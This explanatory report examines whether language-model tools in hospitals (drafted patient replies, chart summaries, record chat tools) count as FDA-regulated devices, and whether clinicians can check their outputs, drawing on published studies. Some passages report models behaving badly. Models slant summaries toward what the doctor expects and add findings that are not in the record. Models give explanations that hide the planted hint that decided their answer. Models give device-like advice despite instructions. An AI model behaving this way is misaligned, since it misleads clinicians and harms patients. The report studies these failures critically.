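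This reading depends on whether the person answering the messages counts as a health care professional. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one live trial whose users included 14 medical assistants alongside doctors and nurses. Most states do not license medical assistants. If one of them edits and sends the reply to the warfarin message, the software may have given its recommendation to someone who is not a health care professional under Criterion 3.

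A critic could argue that the software is a device because the draft is advice to the patient, which the clinician only passes on. The form of the draft supports this argument. The discharge software collects possible instructions for a professional to choose from, but the reply tool writes a finished letter in the doctor's voice, with nothing in it for the doctor to consider.

Still, the FDA looks at who the maker intends to use the tool, and one that sends nothing until a clinician presses a button is fairly clearly meant for the clinician. The critic's argument would be much stronger if the hospital let replies go out without a clinician sending them.

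Under the FDA's existing text, the medical content of a draft is best understood as a recommendation to the clinician, while a purely clerical reply could be administrative. A maker might try to divide the tool along these lines, since the FDA assesses each function separately and the software already sorts messages by type. The division would fail for the warfarin message, because offering that patient an appointment looks like scheduling but is also a judgement that the symptoms can wait.

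### What the drafts contain

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, tested how safe such drafts would be if no one edited them. In the study, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023, GPT-4 wrote 100 short cases of cancer patients with a question about a symptom. An oncologist edited the cases for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases, for a total of 156 assessments.

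The doctors judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 assessments (7.1%) and of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Errors of medical knowledge were less often the cause. For the warfarin message, a similar failure would be a draft that is accurate about ibuprofen but says too little about the stools.

GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to ask the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise. They more often included patient education and advice on self-care and on what to do if things got worse. Such general information is easier to defend under Criterion 3 than an instruction, but it is not always what a patient with an urgent problem needs.

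The drafts also changed what the doctors wrote. The doctors' unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were much closer in content to the original drafts than to the unaided replies. Agreement between doctors on the clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. They ask how much of this is still decision support and how much is the model making the decision. The patients were invented, and doctors might have changed more in replies to patients they knew. But the result bears directly on Criterion 4, which depends on what the maker intends. A maker could sell a tool that leads doctors to rely primarily on its drafts without intending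 them to.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes some drafts from real use at UC San Diego. One draft, replying to a patient with elbow pain, suggested that an X-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary. The researchers considered this clinical advice and outside the tool's scope. The doctor kept only the draft's first sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked to examine the elbow first.

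Another draft offered to write a prescription for a new dose and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. The doctor removed the offer, mentioned the risk of side effects and asked what the patient thought. Neither draft was reckless, but both made treatment suggestions in the doctor's name that the doctor did not agree with.

Other doctors in the study had the opposite complaint. One, whose patients often needed urgent help, found that the tool always recommended scheduling an appointment.

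### How clinicians use them

Clinicians have not used most of the drafts. Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine at Stanford for five weeks in July and August 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the messages and GPT-4 wrote the drafts. A draft was available for 9,621 of the 12,844 messages that received a reply. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. The rate was 44% for primary care pharmacists and 15% for primary care physicians and advanced practice providers.

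The tool saved no measurable time. Clinicians took an average of 260 seconds to read and answer a message before the trial and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the average score for the mental burden of the work fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and exhaustion fell too. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. However, there was no control group, and people often feel better about a new tool at first. Garcia and colleagues report no safety problems, but they set out to measure use, time and well-being, so they could easily have missed a harmful reply.

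UC San Diego ran a more rigorous test in the summer of 2023. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive the tool at once or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who did not take part. They do not name the model, but Hu and colleagues list it as GPT-4. Across 10,679 replies, the tool increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, and did not significantly change writing time. The extra reading time was small in seconds, with the median rising from 26 to 31 seconds per message in the group that started at once.

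The researchers suggest that physicians may have spent the extra time checking drafts for hallucinations. But they also had more to read, and five seconds is not long to check a paragraph of medical advice against a record. One physician who liked the tool reported "worry about inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". Another used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because the patients were less familiar. A draft saves the most thought in those cases, but the clinician is also least able to tell that it is wrong.

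By default, UC San Diego added a line to these replies stating that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. Some states now regulate such disclosures.

Later studies found a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in July 2025, most of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In one live trial, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, by Afshar and colleagues, use was 17.5% among 27 physicians and 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. Clinicians in that trial sent 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, also found low uptake, inconsistent time savings and a nearly universal need for editing.

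These figures support the view that the clinician makes the decision. If most drafts go unused and clinicians edit nearly all the rest, it is hard to argue that they only pass on the software's advice. But they may have rejected drafts for being wordy or beside the point, and might still miss a dangerous omission in a well-written one. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* notes that researchers had not compared drafts in detail with the replies clinicians sent. Experiments with deliberate errors test more directly whether clinicians catch mistakes.

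Most of this evidence also comes from models that hospitals have since replaced. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, October 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems that a hospital managed itself, one built on GPT-4.1 and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 selected messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, against 4.27 for GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for Gemini. The clinicians also expected the other two systems' drafts to take much less effort to edit.

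Cao and colleagues did not measure actual editing time or what happened to patients. Still, if hospitals adopt drafts like these, clinicians will probably use more of them and edit them less. The software's legal status would stay the same, because the maker would still intend a clinician to review every reply. But the review would be a weaker check on the model's advice before it reached the patient.

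## Is a summary of a medical record decision support?

A record summary often recommends nothing, so the separate exclusion Congress wrote for medical records, section 520(o)(1)(C) of the Act, is a more obvious place to start than the four criteria for decision support. A maker would prefer this exclusion because, unlike the one for decision support, it does not require that a professional be able to check the software's reasons.

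The exclusion covers software that serves as an electronic patient record, to the extent that it transfers, stores, converts the format of or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. Three conditions apply:

- Health professionals, or people under their supervision, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records.
- The records must belong to a system with a certificate from the federal programme for health information technology.
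- The maker must not intend the function to interpret or analyse the records for the purpose of diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

The FDA does not enforce the device rules against a record system that lacks only the certificate, so in practice most of the argument is about interpretation and analysis. In *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?*, another step of the FDA's online questionnaire, a maker who says its software does either learns that the product may be a device and moves on to a later step.

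Hospital software does at least four things with records. It displays them, condenses them, interprets them and answers questions about many of them at once.

### Displaying and condensing

Software that shows a patient's letters and test results in date order is clearly a record. The FDA defines this function narrowly. When it revised its examples in 2019 to match the Act, it changed software for "assessing" whether a patient needs an immunisation to software for "documenting" the need, because assessment belongs under decision support. It also replaced "log, track, or trend" with "record" in its description of simple tools for patients with chronic diseases. Both edits suggest that software is more than a record when it draws a conclusion from the entries.

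Hospitals want software that condenses records because the records have become too long for doctors to read before an appointment. One in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*, some 206,000 words, according to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*.

Converting a record to another format normally keeps its content, whereas a summary discards nearly all of it, and the software has to analyse the entries in some way to decide which to keep. This weakens any argument a maker could make that a summary only converts the record into a shorter format. The maker has a better argument about purpose, since Congress withdrew the exclusion only for analysis aimed at diagnosis, treatment or prevention, and the maker might say that the summary is meant to save reading time. That is hard to defend for a summary that a doctor opens just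 before seeing the patient.

The FDA has not settled whether a summary of a medical record is decision support. In August 2026 it asked for comments on generative devices, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency did not say which generative functions are devices.

A cautious maker will therefore also test a summary against the four criteria. Criterion 2 allows software to analyse medical information for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, which the record exclusion does not. But Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations.

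A summary with no recommendation in it seems an awkward fit for Criterion 3, but the FDA counts "patient data reports and summaries", such as discharge papers, among the functions that support recommendations. Its two detailed examples in that category are narrower than software that condenses years of notes into a paragraph. One gathers possible care instructions for discharge papers, and the other uses the record to recommend assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment.

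A discharge summary that a model drafts for a doctor to sign might instead count as administrative support, the category in which the FDA put help with clinical documentation in 2024. But the next doctor will rely on the summary to decide on treatment, so it is not purely administrative.

### One record, three kinds of data

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has been in hospital with pneumonia for three days. Her record holds years of clinic notes, blood tests from each morning, and hourly readings of her oxygen level and heart rate from a bedside monitor. The doctor taking over for the evening asks for a summary, which might include any of the sentences below. Creatinine is measured in the blood to check kidney function, and a rising level usually means the kidneys are working less well.

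| Sentence in the summary | What the software did | Probable legal status |
|---|---|---|
| "Creatinine was 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 on the last three mornings." | Displayed separate results | Not a device |
| "She came in with pneumonia, and her doctors report that she is improving on antibiotics." | Condensed the notes | Non-Device CDS, if the doctor can check it |
| "Her kidney function is falling. Consider dehydration, ibuprofen or infection as causes." | Interpreted separate results and listed options | Non-Device CDS, if the doctor can check it |
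| "Ibuprofen has injured her kidneys." | Interpreted separate results and gave one diagnosis | Device, with enforcement discretion if no other diagnosis is clinically appropriate |
| "Her oxygen has fallen and her heart rate has risen since midnight, so she may be deteriorating." | Analysed hourly readings | Device |

The three creatinine results are probably not a pattern, because the FDA accepts software that interprets the daily blood chemistry of a hospital patient. The sentence about her oxygen is close to the FDA's example of a device that looks for deterioration in hourly readings. The device in that example sends an alert and the summary does not, but Criterion 1 concerns only the input.

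Software that analyses only a short series of measurements can be a device. Another device on the FDA's list analyses five successive intervals between heartbeats, taken from a portable heart monitor's data in the record. It is a device even if it only identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up tests.

The answer would change if a nurse had written in the notes that the patient's oxygen level was drifting down. Software could then repeat the remark, because the nurse had already interpreted the readings.

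The software could also give the oxygen levels at midnight and six in the morning without mentioning a trend. This would look like only displaying device data, which section 520(o)(1)(D) excludes. But if the software chose those readings because they were the highest and lowest, it would already have found the trend, and the doctor would see it at once.

A maker can avoid the problem by giving the model only the notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's early summary tool at UC San Diego, which used only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from clinics and the emergency department. Such a tool meets Criterion 1, but the evening doctor would not learn about the falling oxygen level unless someone had written it down.

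A model can still interpret the rest of a record when monitor data is left out. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, tested a tool that summarised his patients' histories. He told MDedge that when a prostate cancer patient's PSA, a blood marker for the disease, was slightly raised, the model wrote that the cancer had progressed. Small rises are part of normal variation. PSA results from separate visits are ordinary medical information, so the tool would meet Criterion 1, but "disease progression" is a specific diagnostic output. The maker of such a tool may never have intended its summaries to include a diagnosis.

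### The radiologist's findings

One of the FDA's January 2026 examples is closer to what a language model does. The software takes a radiologist's written findings about an image and drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the draft. Enforcement discretion covers this function, but not if the software also analyses the image or draws on sources that no one can verify.

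In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter, of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, thinks the FDA would have regulated this software under the 2022 version because it makes a diagnostic recommendation. Lotter thinks the change opens the door to many uses of language models, but he also warns that the software may generate a wrong recommendation that the professional does not catch.

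A radiology summary without the diagnostic recommendation would presumably meet Criterion 3 and could be Non-Device CDS. Covington calls the example a meaningful step forward but says it is unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools.

The example is also an easy case because the input is one text on one subject, and a professional has to finish the report before anyone else uses it. A chart summary may draw on hundreds of documents written by dozens of people, and no one has to revise or sign it before a doctor acts on it.

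### What to leave out

In a viewpoint published in *JAMA* on 29 January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argue that a summary written by a language model can be accurate and still mislead. There is no single correct way to choose which facts to include or how to order them, and differences in length, organisation and tone can all sway a doctor's interpretation. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes them making this argument.

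EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes Goodman's tests of GPT-4 on a small sample of de-identified hospital documents. When she gave it the same discharge documents and prompt more than once, the summaries listed different conditions and stressed different parts of the patient's history. She also asked for summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, mentioning a concern about a heart attack in one prompt and pneumonia in another. The summaries differed in ways that could matter to treatment. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would then read a history that makes pneumonia look more likely.

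In another test, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever". Fever completes the usual picture of pneumonia, so adding it might lead a doctor to a diagnosis that the original report would not have suggested.

These demonstrations used only a few documents and do not show how often such things happen, but the argument about selection does not depend on the frequency. Emergency doctors routinely summarise a patient in one sentence, the "one-liner". *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes one-liners as cognitively demanding to produce and as a support for rapid decisions. A doctor who leaves an old blood clot out of that sentence has judged it irrelevant to today's chest pain. Software that leaves it out has the same effect on the reader, although no one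 has made that judgement.

Goodman, Yi and Morgan thought that many summary tools would still escape regulation because they produce general language rather than a specific prediction or a numerical estimate of disease. They called the FDA's 2022 guidance an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding oversight, and the 2026 revision has since made oversight easier to avoid. Goodman, Yi and Morgan asked for standards that go beyond accuracy and for clinical tests before wide release. They also wanted the FDA to state that some prompts, such as a request to summarise the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure, turn a summariser into a device.

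This last proposal is hard to fit into existing law, because a product's status depends on what its maker intends, not on what one doctor types. But the uses a maker suggests are evidence of its intent. OpenAI's published examples for its Epic connection include asking which recent laboratory results to review before an appointment. OpenAI is therefore suggesting a use that requires the model to judge which results matter for the patient's care.

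Developers can also make the selection in advance. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart failure patients built from a fixed list of questions about the disease, with key details linked to the source notes. In a small pilot, physicians who used the summaries often finished reviewing the chart faster without losing accuracy. A fixed list lets people see and argue about the selection, and the links help with Criterion 4. But the list also makes plain that the summary is meant for managing a disease, which weakens any claim to the record exclusion.

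### How often summaries are wrong

Kahl and colleagues collected comments on Epic's tool from ten physicians, six in emergency medicine and four in primary care, in August and September 2024. The physicians tried it on recent patient records in a test environment. They rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and wrote comments on 147. Two reviewers then sorted the comments:

- 71 comments praised a summary as accurate or relevant;
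- 46 reported missing information;
- 27 concerned technical limits, mostly on how much text the model could read;
- 20 found something confusing;
- 5 reported false information.

In one case, the summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the software had processed. In another, the summary mixed up moderate and severe narrowing of a heart valve, a difference that can affect whether a patient needs surgery.

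The physicians volunteered these comments, so the counts are not error rates and probably understate omissions in particular. A doctor may recognise a false statement while reading the summary, but would have to go back to the chart to notice an omission, and the summary is meant to save them from doing that.

Some of the omissions occurred because the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. That is about 6,000 words, or 3% of a record as long as *Moby-Dick*, and one physician complained that the limit allowed only two notes. GPT-5.1 can read 400,000 tokens, enough for the whole record, but Kahl and colleagues caution that more input can confuse a model. Every site also used the same prompt, although an emergency doctor and a family doctor look for different things in a chart. Better models will make fewer accidental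 omissions, but they will still have to choose what to include in a summary.

Other studies also found more omissions than inventions. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 randomly selected adult visits to the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco. Kahl and colleagues cite its finding that 47% of 100 summaries omitted clinically relevant information. They also cite Asgari and colleagues (2025), who measured omissions at 3.45% and hallucinations at 1.47% in summaries of 450 clinical notes. The omission figures probably differ so much because the researchers counted different things. If a summary of 30 statements lacks one that it needed, the whole summary counts as faulty, but the error rate per statement is about 3%.

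Doctors also leave things out, so some researchers have compared their summaries with those written by models. At a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was by a physician and which was by a model built into the record system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the model's summaries scored a median of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, against 5 for the physicians'. Correctness was similar, and the model's summaries were more concise. Both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the model's outright.

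*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes a similar comparison in San Francisco, covering 100 hospital stays. The 22 physician reviewers, who did not know who had written each summary, rated the two kinds about equally overall. The model's summaries were less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors, though the reviewers judged the potential for harm to be low. Some errors would also be interpretation, for example if a record gave a change in the dose of a diabetes drug without a reason and the summary supplied one.

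On this evidence, a model's summary is roughly as good as a busy doctor's, though somewhat less complete. That may justify using it, but it does not affect the legal answer, because neither the record exclusion nor the four criteria set a limit on errors.

### Questions across many records

The record exclusion covers the equivalent of a paper chart, so it fits poorly when software answers a question about thousands of patients. The exclusion for administrative support fits better. Congress's examples of such support include "business analytics", "information about patient populations" and "population health management". A manager who asks Epic's SlicerDicer how many patients with diabetes missed an appointment last year is doing what that list describes.

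The software's purpose can change when it answers with a list of patients. If a doctor asks which diabetic patients are due for a blood sugar test, the answer might still be population health management. If it isn't, the FDA accepts reminders for such tests as decision support when they follow practice guidelines. But if a ward doctor asks which patients are most likely to deteriorate tonight, and the software analyses their hourly readings to answer, it is functioning as a medical device.

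A doctor might also ask which drug worked best in similar patients. In its example about chronic lung disease, the FDA accepts software that shows the patient's step counts beside those of people of similar age and disease severity, and points out days with missing data. A language model that replied with only the name of a drug would show neither the comparison nor any gaps in the data, and would fail Criterion 4.

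Users could type all of these questions into the same text box. A maker might instruct the model to refuse some of them, but the model may not comply. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested two popular models and found that they readily gave device-like advice in a range of scenarios, despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidance. Newer models follow instructions better, but a maker would need to test whether they follow these.

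### Would device rules keep analysis out of the record?

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, thinks strict rules do harm here. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), he argues that AI is most useful inside the record system, where it can combine notes, test results and imaging reports and find what a clinician might miss. He feared that under the 2022 guidance almost any such tool could count as a device, and perhaps the entire record system with it. He writes that many record companies had already limited their software to avoid review, leaving analysis to separate products that the FDA could regulate. That was tolerable for a program that reads one kind of scan, but a tool that needs the whole record is hard to sell as a separate module.

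He also cites a study in which GPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians but did not significantly improve the decisions of physicians who used it. He thinks this was partly because they had to open it in a separate window. He proposes exempting tools that add to a clinician's information without making autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions, provided they meet FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then check whether they improve care in actual use.

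The fear for the entire record system seems exaggerated, because the FDA regulates each function separately. The agency also relaxed its policy on single recommendations eleven months after he wrote. One of its new examples combines symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a list of possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. Hospitals have adopted chart summaries quickly, so the rules have not kept summaries out of the record.

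Gottlieb's argument is stronger for the hourly readings. A company whose summary tool reads only notes and daily blood tests can plausibly sell it without review. If the company adds the bedside monitor, the function that analyses those readings becomes a device, so it has a financial reason to leave the readings out. The summary for the patient with pneumonia would then describe her improvement on antibiotics but omit her falling oxygen level. But a doctor who receives warnings from the summary may stop looking at the monitor chart and depend on the software to catch every fall. Review would at least make the company show how many falls the software misses.

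## Can clinicians check what a language model tells them?

A draft reply that gives medical advice, or a summary that interprets a patient's record, is exempt from device regulation only if it also meets Criterion 4, which requires that a health professional be able to review the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA recommends four kinds of information for makers to supply for this purpose, and accepts other methods that achieve the same result. Its guidance also describes two products that fail only Criterion 4: the software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and the software that ranks depression treatments. Both makers had stated clearly what the software was for, who should use it and for which patients, and neither product was for urgent decisions. They failed because the software did not show doctors enough information to check its recommendations.

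### What a maker can disclose

Any maker can state a product's purpose, its users and the patients it suits. For a reply tool, the statement could be fairly exact, such as "for licensed clinicians answering non-urgent messages from adults". A chat box that answers any question about any chart is harder to describe. The FDA gives three detailed examples of products that meet Criterion 4, and each serves patients with one kind of disease. The FDA expects users of these products to have the time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice. A kidney specialist can judge advice from a kidney guideline, but may also ask the chat box about a rash and lack the training to judge its answer.

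*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes how staff at Duke Health in North Carolina used a tool of this kind, which searches a patient's entire record and answers questions about it. In just over three months at the end of 2025, more than 200 staff sent Scout 6,641 queries. About 54% were for summaries or general chart review, but 567 were for help with clinical reasoning or decisions.

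The software around a language model assembles the prompt, so its maker can show beside the answer which items from the record went into it, something the maker of the mammography software did not do. For example, a reply tool could list the patient's age, allergies, current medications and the date of the latest note. The list would show what the model received, but not which items affected the answer.

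The algorithm is a bigger problem. The FDA asks for a plain description of how the maker developed and tested it, including the data used, so that doctors can judge whether the data resemble their own patients. The FDA faulted the maker of the mammography software for not reporting how its training cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, or whether its test cases were independent of the training cases. A company that builds on a foundation model can disclose much less. Much of the text used to train such a model is not about patients, so it can't be broken down by site or ethnicity.

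The company can instead test the finished product on a group of patients and publish the results, as Duke did with Scout. But a test covers only the tasks in it. Duke's trial had seven, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient, while staff queries in the pilot fell into 18 categories. A doctor can infer little about the answers to the 567 queries on clinical reasoning from good results on chart summaries. Duke has clinicians review the output for each new use and adds the reviewed cases to a set for later testing. This is sensible, but the set will always lag behind the queries people type.

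Last, the FDA recommends that the output include the relevant facts about the patient and note any gaps in them. Ordinary code can flag an empty field, and a developer can instruct a language model to list missing information, but neither will flag a drug that the patient takes and nobody recorded.

Clinicians may also be unable to tell how uncertain a model's answer is. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* points out that a model can cite suitable sources and still state a diagnosis without indicating how likely it is to be right or what the alternatives are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then reworded each question three times while trying to keep the clinical facts the same. The models kept their original answer between 49% and 90% of the time,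 depending on the model. In one case about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini changed its diagnosis on one of the three versions. A doctor who asks a question once cannot tell whether another wording would have changed the answer.

The depression software failed because it did not supply the drugs' warnings or the studies behind its ranking. A language model that answers from its training alone would fail for the same reasons, since it has no set of studies to attach. A product that searches a collection of guidelines or trials and writes from what it finds could attach those sources. It could come close to the FDA's chemotherapy example if it also explained how it chose the studies.

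### Checking an answer and knowing the reason for it

Another fault the FDA found in the mammography software was that the doctor could not learn which variables had most influenced its recommendations. The agency also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In software with fixed rules, such as a program that matches patients to a treatment guideline, the matching rule both supports the advice and causes the software to give it, so a doctor can check both by checking the rule.

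The reasons a language model gives for an answer can differ from what produced it. If a doctor asks which facts mattered most, the model generates a list in the same way as any other text, so the facts in it may not be the ones that led to the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a checklist can verify what a model states but not why, since even a full and accurate answer may not depend on the reasons given for it. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

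Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the same exam style. Without a hint, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs and the other two models' explanations almost never did, so many explanations left out what had decided the answer.

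Nobody in a clinic tells a model that the correct answer is option B, and the companies have since released newer models. But doctors often give milder hints, such as the mention of pneumonia in Goodman's test of record summaries. If the model's explanation leaves out the hint, the doctor could take the answer as a second opinion when it partly repeats the doctor's own.

Both research teams also removed parts of the question. Afolabi and colleagues took out one reasoning step at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues asked each model for the clinical concepts behind its answer and removed them one by one, which changed the answer for 23.3% of the concepts. Both teams treat the low figures as a sign that models often justify an answer after the fact.

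That conclusion is too strong for this test. A diagnosis that rests on five findings can survive the loss of any one of them, and a careful doctor's diagnosis often would too. This may also explain why, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%). Easy questions contain more clues than needed, and a model that is unsure may change its answer by chance. Bolla and colleagues caution that they tested how the output responds and did not look inside the model.

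When they asked a model the same question ten times, it usually gave the same answer, but the average overlap between its lists of key factors was only 3% to 14%. Differences in wording may explain some of this. Even so, a doctor who asked again for the key variables behind a recommendation would get a different list.

How much this matters for Criterion 4 depends on whether Congress meant the "basis" of a recommendation to be the evidence that supports it or the process that produced it. The first reading fits the purpose of the criterion better, since a doctor who can confirm the advice from a good source doesn't need to rely on the software. If a draft warns a patient on warfarin against ibuprofen, the doctor can check the drug label without needing to know why the model wrote the warning.

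This reading works less well for a recommendation that weighs many things at once. If the software lists three antidepressants in order of preference, the doctor can confirm every fact about each drug and still not know why the first ranked above the second, and there may be no document that settles it. The FDA expects the chemotherapy software to provide the basis for its ranking. A language model can write a basis for its own ranking, but the doctor has no way of knowing whether that is how the model actually produced it. The doctor has the same problem with a record summary, where the hard question is usually why the model left something out.

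### Do linked sources support the claims beside them?

Many makers now link each statement to the passage it came from. One such tool, Scout, also highlights the relevant text. Gao and colleagues tested it with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff, who each completed ten realistic tasks, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. The researchers asked them to verify their work when they used Scout. The tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 minutes without it. Senior doctors who did not know which method had produced each result rated accuracy about the same and completeness somewhat higher with Scout.

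The team also checked individual claims by hand. In the output for five patients, they judged six of 187 claims unsupported, or about 3%. Two of the six were true but lacked a proper citation, and leaving them out lowers the rate to about 2%. The main errors in the other four were symptoms in the wrong category and outdated information that a later note contradicted. Every claim had some related content in the chart. The sample is very small, and the team that built Scout did the checking, but the result is encouraging.

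Links help doctors catch invented statements but work badly for catching omissions, so outdated information is the more worrying of the two errors. A doctor who clicks a link will probably find the older note, see that it agrees with the claim and move on. To discover the contradiction, the doctor would have to search for the later note, which the tool is meant to make unnecessary.

References to the medical literature are less dependable when a model writes them from memory, because it can easily produce a plausible title and journal whether or not the paper exists. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of ear, nose and throat teaching, describes studies in which chatbots gave wrongly attributed or non-existent references. Linking to a document the software has retrieved prevents non-existent references but not wrong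 attribution, since the document may not support the sentence beside it.

It is also unclear how often clinicians open the links when no researcher has asked them to. Scout's users rated their own performance slightly lower with the tool than with the record alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that people gain confidence from finding the information themselves, and that checking a machine's account of it does not make them as familiar with the patient.

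### Do clinicians catch the errors?

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten resident physicians at NYU Langone Health in New York edited accounts of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one account by a physician and one by a model built into the record system, and the residents did not know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to edit. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found that the model's were more complete but contained more invented statements, some of which the residents had left in.

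Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, note that the residents did not know the patients and may not have had time to spot subtle errors. But doctors who cover for colleagues work under similar conditions. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in these summaries to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. William Small, who led the study, told Becker's that clinicians need to know that AI can convince them its output is correct.

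Human review can work well in other circumstances. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, reports that checking by people cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note has usually just heard or spoken the words in it, so already knows what it should contain, unlike someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar patient's chart.

Experiments with deliberate errors measure the problem more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six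 recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a 14-point difference after statistical adjustment.

The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the average, which also includes the three cases without errors. If the loss came entirely from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

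Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the readers reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study did not test a language model, and the 30% error rate in the later suggestions is high for a product on sale. The early run of correct suggestions is realistic, though, since a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was often wrong from the start.

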